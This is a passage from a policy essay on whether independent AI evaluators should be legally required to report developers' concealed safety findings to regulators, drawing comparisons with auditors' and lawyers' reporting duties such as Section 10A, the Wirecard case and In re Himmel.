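They do not define how serious a concern must be, or how sure the evaluator must be, before the concern goes to the board. An agreement that let evaluators report to government would have to settle both points in advance. It could cover potential violations of the law and imminent threats to safety, their examples of cases serious enough for a government body. An evaluator could then report run 47 if the developer's public statement about its tests might have been unlawful, but perhaps not if the developer had only left out an alarming result that it was clearly free to keep private.

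Charnock and colleagues would also protect individual evaluators who report "reasonably held concerns" about serious risks or wrongdoing, a standard close to reasonable belief. The protection would cover retaliation by the evaluator's own employer or the developer, and agreements would exempt these reports from confidentiality. Evaluators would be allowed to report but not required to.

### What other proposals would send to regulators

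*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a broader proposal, covers reports to government in a single phrase. The public would get a summary or redacted version of each audit, and the full report would go to the board, executives and, "in some cases", regulators.

Unlike with escalation, if a regulator routinely receives every full report, the auditor does not have to decide whether a finding is bad enough to justify an accusation, and the developer cannot blame the auditor for sending it. But officials may take a long time to notice a serious concealment deep in a long technical report. A duty to send a separate notice would draw attention to it.

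Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now and recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI. It would therefore be unfair to punish an evaluator just because a developer deceived it. That excuse does not apply to an evaluator that found the concealment and said nothing, because reporting it requires no special technical ability.

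Brundage and colleagues also propose two measures that would make a duty to report less risky for auditors and easier to enforce. Legal safe harbours would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. An oversight body, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This power is meant to keep standards high, but a legislature could also use it to punish auditors who fail to report.

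The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has set minimum conditions for independence. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties or payments that depend on the result. The OpenAI investigation met these conditions only in part. The evaluators took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did not have full editorial control, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. The conditions, at least in that summary, do not address reporting to a government.

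### Would a duty to report cost evaluators their access?

The main objection to requiring evaluators to report is that developers would stop letting them in. A developer that hosted evaluators would risk an official investigation every time they found something, and a rival could avoid that risk by admitting none. Charnock and colleagues worry about this even without a duty to report, because assessments already create legal and reputational risks for the developers that volunteer. They expect that some developers might refuse to take part and others might allow only shallow access.

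A duty to report could deter even honest developers from giving evaluators access, because developers do not always know what evaluators will find. Anthropic's search of its test transcripts in July, for example, missed an incident. An honest company could reasonably fear a regulator's reaction to a problem it had not known about. A narrower duty would reduce that fear. It could apply, for example, only when a developer knew of a serious danger and kept concealing it after the evaluator had raised the matter with the board.

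The events of 2026 are some evidence that developers can tolerate criticism. Anthropic promised permanent access after METR published weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI twice invited evaluators back when they had questions or complaints about the data. Neither company was risking much, though, because in each case the evaluators reported to the developer first, and the Hugging Face attack was already public. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would invite evaluators who were required to report serious concealment to a regulator.

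Legislators could avoid the problem by making access compulsory. On the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on the OpenAI investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted the company to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and thought the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity if developers would not offer it.

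Regulators in other industries already place inspectors inside companies. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and the main regulator of national banks keeps staff permanently inside those with more than $500 billion in assets. A plant or bank that dislikes an inspector's report cannot end the inspections. These inspectors work for the government, so they don't need a separate duty to tell it what they find, but a private evaluator would. A legislature can require access without creating that duty, as Illinois did with the compulsory audits that begin in 2028.

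Compulsory access would also remove the competitive advantage of staying closed, because every large developer would have to accept it. But it would not guarantee candour. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. A company could also send more of its safety discussions through lawyers to try to keep them privileged. Penalties for obstructing evaluators would help with deliberate concealment, but they would do little about an engineer who decides not to mention something in an informal conversation.

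The objection is therefore strong if the duty applies only to evaluators whom developers invite, but much weaker if the law also requires developers to give evaluators access. Developers might still show evaluators less than they otherwise would, but they could no longer avoid the duty by having no evaluators.

### Dependence on the next invitation

METR does not accept payment from developers for assessments of this kind, so it avoids the dependence on fees that affects company auditors. But it still needs developers to give it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew while writing their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive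 conclusions.

They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different without that pressure. An evaluator that was allowed but not required to report would face the same pressure. Each time it found something troubling, it would have to weigh the value of reporting it against the work it might lose. A legal duty to report would make this easier, because the evaluator could truthfully tell the developer that it had no choice. The duty would have to apply to all evaluators, because otherwise developers could hire one that was free to keep quiet.

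Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to protect evaluators' independence, including cooling-off periods before they take jobs with developers they have assessed, and staff rotation so that nobody spends years beside the people they are checking. Rotation would be difficult now because few people are qualified and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems. Where it is impractical, they recommend that colleagues from outside the embedded team periodically review its findings. Developers would then have to let more people read sensitive reports than Anthropic did in March, when only some of Rein's colleagues received even a redacted copy.

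## Company auditors who find illegal acts

Since 1996, American law has required auditors of public companies, in some cases, to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when a client breaks the law and will not put things right. AI evaluators have no such duty. Auditors depend on their clients for access to records, as evaluators do, and also for their fees, so their experience helps show whether a legal duty can overcome that dependence.

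### From a first doubt to the SEC

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in December 1995, sets out auditors' duties regarding illegal acts. It defines an illegal act as any act or omission that violates a law or a regulation with the force of law, so it need not involve accounting. Auditors must design their work to detect illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts. They need not search for other illegal acts, but they must respond if they come across one.

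The process starts when an auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", whether or not it seems important to the accounts. It then has up to five steps:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. If so, it considers the possible effect on the accounts, including fines and damages.
2. It informs the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, a group of independent directors, knows about the act. It can skip this step only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
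3. It reports to the board of directors if it concludes that three conditions hold. The act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to make the auditor resign or depart from its standard audit report.
4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

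Suppose an auditor finds that a listed software company has backdated contracts to inflate its revenue by a fifth, and the chief executive refuses to correct the accounts. The auditor reports to the board on a Monday. The company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday. If the auditor has no copy of the notice by then, its own report must reach the SEC by the end of Wednesday. The steps before the report to the board have no fixed deadline, so weeks may pass between the auditor's first doubt and that Monday.

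An auditor must inquire when it has information indicating that someone may have broken the law, even if it doesn't believe that anyone did. The threshold for telling the SEC is much higher, because the auditor must first conclude that all three conditions are met. An early mistake, such as misreading an invoice, therefore leads to some unnecessary questions but not to a report to the SEC.

It also gives a dishonest client plenty of warning. The auditor must tell the SEC only if management fails to act, so a company that corrects its accounts in time can keep the matter private. A similar rule for AI would let a developer that had hidden a failed test avoid a report to the regulator by quietly correcting its published results. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone relied on the false results in the meantime.

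Section 10A gives narrow protection to auditors that report. Private parties cannot sue an auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under the last step. The protection does not expressly cover what the auditor told managers earlier, and it does not stop the client from replacing the auditor. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send a required report, along with anyone else who caused the failure. An auditor that never reaches a conclusion on the three conditions cannot be fined this way, though the SEC can still use its general powers against it for a careless audit.

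### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

Few cases reach the SEC. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office, counted six reports up to December 1999 in its *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000). GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) put the total at 29 by 15 May 2003. By comparison, the SEC's enforcement division handled about 600 cases in a single year, and about 23% of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing.

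Representative John Dingell, who had asked for the second count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter on the website of the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats. But the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, thought that in most cases managers or directors dealt with the illegal act once the auditor raised it, so no report was necessary.

The SEC may receive few reports because the threat of a report makes companies behave, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusions that would oblige them to report. The SEC had some evidence of the second explanation. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, the first in October 2000. Six had settled. In five of those, the auditors accepted suspensions of between one and ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid penalties. But when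 the SEC examined seven other cases for the earlier count, it concluded that four involved no apparent illegal act that required a report.

The reports that the SEC did receive were useful. It told GAO that it investigated all of them. Of the 29 companies reported, 8 had faced SEC action by May 2003 and 10 were still under investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had agreed to correct the problem. The reports are not public, so investors could not have learned about these cases from them.

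When a public company and its auditor part ways, the company must quickly file a public notice describing certain disagreements between them. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in its 2002 financial year and used them to look for missing Section 10A reports. No such rule applies when an AI developer and an evaluator part ways, so there may be no public record if an evaluator resigns in protest.

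### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

GAO's count cannot show how often auditors missed or ignored fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started instead with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They removed the lawsuits that seemed weak, which left 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. For each one, they read about 800 news articles on average to find out who had prompted its exposure. In the case of Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

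The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Journalists and academics | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other public or self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
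| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Section 10A was in force for almost the whole period, yet auditors exposed fewer frauds than journalists did, and banks exposed none. Dyck and his co-authors relate the lack of exposures by banks to the legal scholar John Coffee's argument that banks had neither a duty nor a right to disclose a client's doubtful conduct, although a bank may have quietly refused to do business with a company it distrusted.

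The figures probably understate what auditors do. If an auditor makes a client correct its accounts before anyone else notices, there is no scandal and the case never enters the sample. The frauds are also only alleged, and most of the cases were settled without any admission of wrongdoing.

Auditors that expose fraud are more likely to lose the client. Half of the 16 auditors that did so lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed the fraud and a usual rate of 5% for large companies. In most cases the client ended the relationship. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that auditors that exposed fraud made up for this by attracting new clients. They also mention that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen promoted a partner after the SEC had suspended him over his work for Waste Management.

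Auditors' share of the exposures rose from 6% to 24% after October 2002, when the profession adopted a tougher standard on looking for fraud. It is hard to attribute the rise to the standard alone, because Congress had reformed auditing that summer, Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, and the numbers are small. But the rise suggests that a duty to report fraud achieves more when auditors must also look for it.

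Financial rewards also made a difference. People who expose fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Auditors had no comparable reward for reporting a client, and they had a good chance of losing the client if they did.

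### BCCI and the duty of British auditors

British auditors of banks and other financial firms must tell the regulator sooner than American auditors do. Their duty dates from the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had its headquarters in London and hid enormous losses behind fictitious loans and unrecorded deposits.

At the time, an auditor was allowed but not required to pass information about a bank to the Bank of England, which supervised British banks. In 1990, BCCI's auditor, Price Waterhouse, found transactions that it considered false or deceitful. The Bank of England commissioned a formal report from the firm in March 1991. Regulators in several countries closed BCCI on 5 July, shortly after the Bank received the report.

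Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended in 1992 that Parliament turn the auditors' permission to report into a duty. Regulations imposed the duty in 1994, and a European directive the following year required other member states to adopt similar rules. But Bingham also criticised the Bank of England for not pursuing hard enough the warnings it had received well before 1991, a failure that a duty to report would not have fixed.

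The current British rules date from 2001. An auditor must report to the regulator when it reasonably believes that the firm has or may have broken a relevant requirement, and that the breach may be materially significant to the regulator's decision whether to use its powers. It must also report when it reasonably believes that the firm may not remain a going concern. An auditor that passes on information in good faith does not breach any duty to its client if it reasonably believes the information is relevant to the regulator's work. The regulator can discipline or disqualify an auditor that fails to report.

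The word "may" lowers the threshold for reporting considerably, because the auditor needs only a reasonable belief in a possibility. The auditor also does not have to wait for the managers to fail to act. Auditors normally tell the directors about a report, but professional standards allow them to go straight to the regulator when they doubt the directors' honesty.

The British standard of importance would also suit AI better than the American one, because it depends on whether the regulator would want to know, while the American standard depends on whether the accounts are affected. Under an AI law with the British standard, an evaluator might have to report a failed test that the developer had hidden, even if the failure cost the developer nothing, provided that a regulator existed with the power to respond.

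### Permission under the accountants' ethics code

Most accountants outside finance work under looser rules. In 2017, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, whose code many national bodies adopt, introduced rules on "non-compliance with laws and regulations" (NOCLAR). The rules cover known and suspected violations of laws on fraud, data protection, the environment, and public health and safety, among others.

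An auditor that finds a possible violation must try to understand it, discuss it with management and, where appropriate, the board, and advise them to correct it. If they do not respond properly, the auditor considers whether the public interest requires further action, such as resigning or telling an authority. The auditor should weigh how much harm the violation may do, whether a suitable authority exists, and whether the law would protect the auditor from liability or retaliation. If no law forbids the report, making it does not breach the code's duty of confidentiality. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent violation that would cause substantial harm, the auditor may go to the authority immediately.

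Under NOCLAR, the international ethics standard for accountants on non-compliance with laws and regulations, auditors have a duty to respond to illegal acts but usually only permission to report them. The standard-setting board's first draft, in 2012, would have required auditors to report certain illegal acts to an authority. The board dropped this requirement after many accountants objected that it would expose them to lawsuits in countries without legal protection, and that clients would tell them less. The American profession adopted its own version in 2023, which keeps client information confidential unless the client consents or the law requires disclosure.

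The objection about protection is a good one, because a legislature can grant immunity from suit but an international ethics board cannot. However, an accountant who is permitted, not required, to report could well lose the client by doing so. METR's researchers were under the same pressure at OpenAI, and it gives the accountant a strong reason to decide that the public interest does not require a report.

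### Wirecard

The case of the German payments company Wirecard shows the risk of relying on a duty to report alone. Its auditor, EY, approved its accounts for about a decade. On 18 June 2020, EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in cash existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

EY had depended on its client, Wirecard, for evidence as well as for work. The money was supposed to be in accounts that trustees held in Asia. Asking a bank directly how much it holds is one of the most basic checks in auditing, but the Financial Times reported that for several years EY had not done this with the main bank in Singapore and had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

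A whistleblower had also reportedly warned EY in 2016 that Wirecard managers had committed fraud in connection with an acquisition in India. EY's specialists began to investigate, but Wirecard's management stopped the investigation in 2018 before it had established whether the allegations were true. EY then approved Wirecard's 2017 accounts.

An EU regulation that has applied since 2016 already required auditors to act on suspicion. If the auditor of a listed company suspects fraud, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, the auditor must invite the company to investigate and must inform the authorities if the company does not. Wirecard could point to an investigation, however incomplete, so EY could argue that it had nothing to report. Section 10A is better on this point because its test is whether the company's response was timely and appropriate, and an abandoned investigation would not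 meet that test.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard and banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and certain other important clients. By then Wirecard had been exposed, mainly by outsiders with no duty to report. Short sellers and Financial Times reporters had raised doubts for years, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

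American law tries to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Section 10A requires the audit committee, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, to hire and pay the auditor. The audit firm may not provide the client with bookkeeping, management or various other services during the audit. The partners in charge must rotate after five years, and a firm generally may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit in the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want comparable safeguards for AI audits, including standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. That problem remains unsolved in financial auditing, where clients still pay their auditors.

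### When Section 10A would reach an AI developer

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have listed shares, so Section 10A already applies to their auditors. It applies to a privately owned developer's auditors once the developer files a registration statement to sell shares to the public, even before the statement takes effect, unless the developer withdraws it. A draft submitted for confidential review probably does not trigger the section, because the SEC does not treat it as filed.

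The duty applies to the accounting firm that audits a listed developer's financial statements. It does not apply to firms that test the developer's models, or to the auditors who will start checking compliance with Illinois's AI law in 2028.

Suppose a listed developer's auditors read its board minutes and find a remark that a new model failed run 47 and that the published safety report omits the failure. Because state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, the auditors have information that an illegal act may have occurred. They must investigate and, unless it is clearly inconsequential, make sure the audit committee knows. This would help because the independent directors may not have realised that the report was misleading.

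The matter would probably go no further. California's maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.05% of the profit of a developer that makes $2 billion a year before tax. Auditors often begin to consider an amount material at around 5%, here $100 million, although a smaller amount can be material for other reasons. If the violation has no material effect on the accounts, Section 10A does not require the auditors to report it to the board, and they would not report it to the SEC.

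A European fine could change the answer. The maximum, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million for this developer, or 30% of its profit. But the accountants would have to judge how likely a fine of that size was, with little record of Commission fines on model providers to guide them.

Concealment sometimes costs a company far more than the penalty for it. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise's first written report to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. The company later admitted submitting a false report and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000, a trivial sum for General Motors. But California had suspended Cruise's permit and the company had stopped its driverless service nationwide, which led to a restructuring that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An accountant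 who considered only the likely fine would have missed the effect on the business.

Most safety facts would never reach this stage. A dangerous test result that the developer was free to keep private is not an illegal act. Accountants also seldom see such results, since they examine contracts, invoices and bank records, and don't normally read the logs of a model's tests. American auditing standards distinguish laws that directly determine figures in the accounts, such as tax law, from laws on matters such as workplace safety or the environment, whose effect is usually limited to a possible fine or lawsuit. An ordinary audit includes no procedures designed to find violations of the second group.

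The board that oversees auditors of American public companies proposed in 2023 to make them look more actively for legal violations that could materially affect the accounts. Accounting firms replied that this would require them to judge areas of law in which they had no expertise. The board does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The firms' objection would be especially strong for AI, because an accountant could read the complete record of a test without understanding that the model had failed.

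### AI incidents in securities filings

Financial consequences also determine much of what listed companies tell investors about AI. Companies must disclose information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, which leaves out many events that harm other people. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how often publicly known incidents appear in companies' filings with the SEC. Of 1,389 incidents between 2019 and 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports, they could match 307 to 21 American listed companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

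The filings identified only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For another 3, they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation but did not clearly describe the incident. In 278 cases the company wrote only in general terms about a similar technology or a similar kind of harm, and in 194 of those it covered one but not the other. In the remaining 22 cases the search found nothing related.

The count of 4 is slightly uncertain because a second reader classified all three lawsuit cases differently. After reviewing them, Chincholikar and Chawla moved one, about data General Motors had collected from drivers, into the group of identified incidents, which raises the count to 5. However these cases are classified, no more than 7 incidents left a specific trace in the filings. The researchers also read in full every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no disclosure that their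 searches had missed.

The incidents that companies disclosed in their filings had usually cost them money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million after closing a business that used an algorithm to buy houses, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for Cruise. Companies did not specifically disclose any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors.

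Chincholikar and Chawla caution that this does not prove that any company broke the law. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors, and SEC filings are not meant to list every accident. The study covers only incidents that had already become public, so it cannot measure how many events companies kept secret. But if filings rarely identify incidents that newspapers have reported, investors can hardly expect them to reveal a test that nobody outside the developer knows about.

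A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings before and after each one, and counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned that type of risk, even without identifying the incident. Even by this easier test, the companies had never disclosed the relevant type of risk in half of the cases. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged things such as public information or democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

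Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record the risks companies face but omit much of the harm to other people. They see two remedies. Companies could be required to disclose their effects on other people as well as on investors, or public authorities could hold companies to account for such harm, which would make it a financial cost that matters to investors. The second remedy would also bring more safety violations within Section 10A, because larger penalties are more likely to have a material effect on the accounts.

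*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smaller change, in which the SEC would issue guidance on which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of access to another company's model. Most of these would disrupt a business, but a developer can leave a failed safety test out of its published results without interrupting its service.

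## Lawyers who must report other lawyers

Lawyers in almost every American state are supposed to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, whether opponents, strangers or partners in the same firm. Washington State Bar News' *Tough Call* (2022) traces the duty to 1908, when the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's main national body, put it in Canon 29 of its ethics code. The profession largely regulates itself under the state supreme courts, and the ABA Journal's *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers* points out that lawyers are often best placed to know what other lawyers have done.

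### What Model Rule 8.3 leaves out

The ABA publishes Model Rules, which bind lawyers once a state's highest court adopts them. It cannot discipline anyone itself. Under Model Rule 8.3, a lawyer who knows that another lawyer has broken the professional rules must inform the appropriate authority if the breach raises a "substantial question" about that lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-508.3. Reporting professional misconduct* follows this wording. Washington State replaced the ABA's "shall" with "should", so reporting is strongly recommended there but not required.

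The rule requires actual knowledge. Suspecting a violation is not enough, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's guidance for lawyers. A lawyer who hears at a dinner that a rival steals from clients does not have to report it or find out more, whereas a company auditor with the same kind of information would have to inquire.

The Daily Journal's *New CRPC Rule 8.3 that mandates we report each other* explains that "substantial question" refers to how serious the misconduct is, not to the standard of proof. Stealing a client's money is serious enough to qualify, while missing one filing deadline usually isn't. A lawyer who keeps practicing after illness has made him incompetent may also have to be reported.

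The exception for client confidences exempts more misconduct from the reporting duty than any other exception. It covers nearly all information relating to a client's case, whatever its source, and lawyers mostly learn about each other's misconduct while working on cases. They can report such information only if the client consents. According to Cohen & Malad's *To report or not to report*, a lawyer may not even ask for consent if the report would harm the client's interests. For example, a client negotiating to get stolen money back from her former lawyer might not want him disbarred before he has earned enough to repay her.

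### The suspension of James Himmel

The best-known case on the duty to report, *In re Himmel* (1988), began with a client in that position. The facts come from the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion.

Tammy Forsberg had a motorcycle accident in 1978 and later hired a lawyer, John Casey, to claim compensation. In 1981 he settled her claim for $35,000. He was entitled to a third but kept it all. Forsberg spent two years trying to collect her share, about $23,200, and got $5,000. In March 1983 she hired James Himmel, who would receive a third of anything he recovered beyond what Casey owed her.

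Himmel spoke to the insurance company, its lawyer, Forsberg's family and Casey, and established that Casey had misappropriated the money. In April he drafted a settlement under which Casey would pay $75,000 and Forsberg would not start any criminal, civil or disciplinary action against him. Himmel stood to earn about $17,000. Casey did not pay, so Himmel sued him in 1985 and won a $100,000 judgment, which Casey did not pay in full. Himmel eventually recovered $10,400 for Forsberg and took no fee.

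Himmel never reported Casey to the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which licenses and investigates Illinois lawyers. The ARDC contacted him instead, to ask about the lawsuit. Casey agreed to be disbarred in November 1985, and two months later the ARDC's administrator charged Himmel with failing to report him.

Nobody disputed the facts. Himmel argued that Forsberg had already gone to the ARDC, though she had apparently only asked for a complaint form and never returned it. The court thought his argument irrelevant, because a client's complaint does not discharge her lawyer's own duty to report. He also argued that she had told him to get her money back and do nothing else. The court answered that a client cannot excuse a lawyer from the profession's rules.

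Himmel's best argument was that he had learned of the theft from a client. Illinois required lawyers to report only "unprivileged" knowledge, and attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence to get legal advice. But Forsberg had talked about the theft in front of her mother and her fiancé, and had let Himmel discuss it with the insurer and with Casey. The court held that the information was not privileged.

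One disciplinary board had recommended a private reprimand and another had wanted to drop the case, but the court suspended Himmel for a year. Illinois Issues (1988) noted that this was a stiffer penalty than anyone had proposed in the earlier proceedings. The court gave him credit for the money he had recovered, for waiving his fee and for eleven years without a complaint. But his silence had interfered with the investigation of Casey, who according to the administrator went on to take many other clients' money. The settlement especially troubled the judges. They concluded that Himmel and Forsberg had both committed a minor crime under Illinois law called compounding a crime, which meant accepting something of value for a promise not to prosecute an offender.

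Himmel might well have escaped discipline under the ABA's present wording, which exempts everything a lawyer learns on a case. All he knew came from representing Forsberg, and she had told him to take no other action. Illinois still exempts only privileged communications, so its lawyers have much more to report.

### What the Illinois figures can show

In the twenty years after the ruling, the ARDC received over 10,000 reports from lawyers, and in some years these led to one in five of its formal disciplinary complaints. The ARDC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) has yearly figures from 2010 to 2025, when lawyers submitted 7,909 of the 83,202 grievances (9.5%) but 739 of the 2,095 that led to formal complaints (35%). About 9% of lawyers' reports led to formal complaints, compared with about 2% of grievances from everyone else. These rates are approximate because a formal complaint may come more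 than a year after the grievance, but the gap is too wide for delay to explain. Lawyers seem to be much better than other people at recognising misconduct that a regulator can prove.

It is harder to say that *Himmel* caused the reports. Both sets of figures start after the ruling, so they give no baseline. They also include reports that lawyers would have made without any duty, perhaps to help a client or hurt a rival. At about the same time, federal prosecutors were exposing bribery in the Chicago courts in the Greylord investigation, and disciplinary hearings became public in 1989. Disbarments rose from 32 in 1988 to 60 in 1989, but Illinois Issues (1991) attributed 23 of the 60 to Greylord, and total disbarments fell to 33 in 1990.

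Some evidence suggests that lawyers continued to think about the duty. In 2011 the ARDC answered 4,603 ethics questions from lawyers, and the duty to report was the most common subject. Reports then fell from 651 in 2012 to 416 in 2025, although the number of registered lawyers grew by about 9%.

### California after Girardi

For decades, California had no version of the ABA's rule requiring lawyers to report other lawyers' misconduct. Hinshaw's *California's New "Snitch" Rule Means Attorneys Must Report Other Attorneys' Misconduct* (2023) describes California as the only state without one until August 2023.

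California dropped its opposition to a reporting duty because of Thomas Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles trial lawyer who stole millions of dollars from his clients' settlements. A federal jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. Gibson Dunn's *We're All Snitches Now* (2024) quotes State Senator Thomas Umberg, who told a hearing that many lawyers, including some in Girardi's own firm, had noticed his violations but had no duty to report him. Umberg said this had long delayed justice for the victims. But the lack of a duty explains only part of the delay, because the State Bar, which disciplines California's lawyers, later disclosed that it had received about 200 complaints about Girardi over four decades. As with the Bank of England and BCCI, more reports would have done little good unless the regulator acted on them.

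The California Supreme Court (2023) approved the new rule that June. The State Bar of California's *Rule 8.3 Reporting Professional Misconduct* (2023) requires lawyers to report "without undue delay" when they know of "credible evidence" that another lawyer has committed a crime or engaged in dishonesty, fraud or misappropriation. As in the ABA's rule, the conduct must raise a substantial question about that lawyer's honesty or fitness. Lawyers may report lesser breaches but need not.

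"Knows" still means actual knowledge, as Keystone Law's *Attorney Ethical Misconduct* explains, but lawyers now have to know only that credible evidence of misconduct exists, not that the misconduct happened. This makes it much harder to justify silence by saying there might be an innocent explanation. The duty may also apply to conduct from before August 2023 if a lawyer knows of the evidence now, according to the State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

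Karp (2024), in *Calif. 'Snitch Rule' Drives Atty Ethics Reports ... And Confusion*, reported the first results. From August 2023 to March 2024, the State Bar received 604 complaints from lawyers, 82% more than in the same months a year earlier. Lawyers filed 63% of them, about 380, under the new rule. The 82% rise works out to only about 270 additional complaints, so some of the 380 probably replaced complaints that lawyers would have made anyway. George Cardona, the State Bar's chief trial counsel, said his best guess was that the rule explained at least part of the rise, but he could not be certain.

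Lawyers' reports were still a small part of the 15,000 to 17,000 complaints that the State Bar receives each year, and the number of reports does not show how many were justified. Ethics specialists told Karp that anxious lawyers were reporting as a precaution because they didn't know what counted as credible evidence. The rule's official comment allows "a measure of judgment", a phrase that Tuft, in *Applying a 'measure of judgment' in Rules of Professional Conduct*, considers imprecise.

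### Reasonable belief in England

English solicitors must report misconduct on less evidence. Their old rule required them to report "serious misconduct" promptly, but many thought it best to wait until they had established the facts conclusively, according to St Paul's Chambers' *Widening the circumstances around reporting an issue to the SRA*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which licenses solicitors, explained in a board paper that it had redrafted the duty partly so that it could act early to protect the public (SRA, 2019).

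Under paragraph 7.7 of the current code, solicitors must promptly report facts they "reasonably believe are capable of amounting to a serious breach", even if they do not believe that a breach occurred. Paragraph 7.8 also requires them to tell the SRA anything they reasonably believe it should know so that it can investigate. The law firm Kingsley Napley calls paragraph 7.8's threshold clearly lower, and says it is meant for solicitors who cannot be sure what the facts amount to.

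Suppose a lawyer takes over an injury claim and asks her client's previous lawyer for the settlement money he holds. He stalls, and his former bookkeeper calls to tell her that he "borrows" from clients. Model Rule 8.3 does not apply, because she does not know of any theft. In California, it is debatable whether one unsupported call is credible evidence. In England, she should probably report it under paragraph 7.8, because the SRA, unlike her, can inspect his accounts.

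A week later, the bookkeeper sends her a bank statement showing the whole settlement moving into the lawyer's personal account. This is very likely credible evidence in California and clearly enough for paragraph 7.7 in England. Under the Model Rule she could still say she did not know of a theft, because the client might have agreed to a loan, though a tribunal might not believe her. If her client refused consent, the confidentiality exceptions would probably excuse her from reporting in most of America, including California.

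Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for not reporting in England. The SRA's *Reporting and notification obligations* advises that the public interest is likely to justify disclosing confidential information to the regulator. Disclosing privileged information requires the client's consent or a formal demand from the SRA. Solicitors may not punish anyone for reporting to the SRA or use a non-disclosure agreement to stop them. A Californian statute makes it a disciplinary offence for a lawyer even to seek an agreement that hides misconduct from the State Bar, so it would forbid Himmel's settlement whether or not he had a duty to report Casey.

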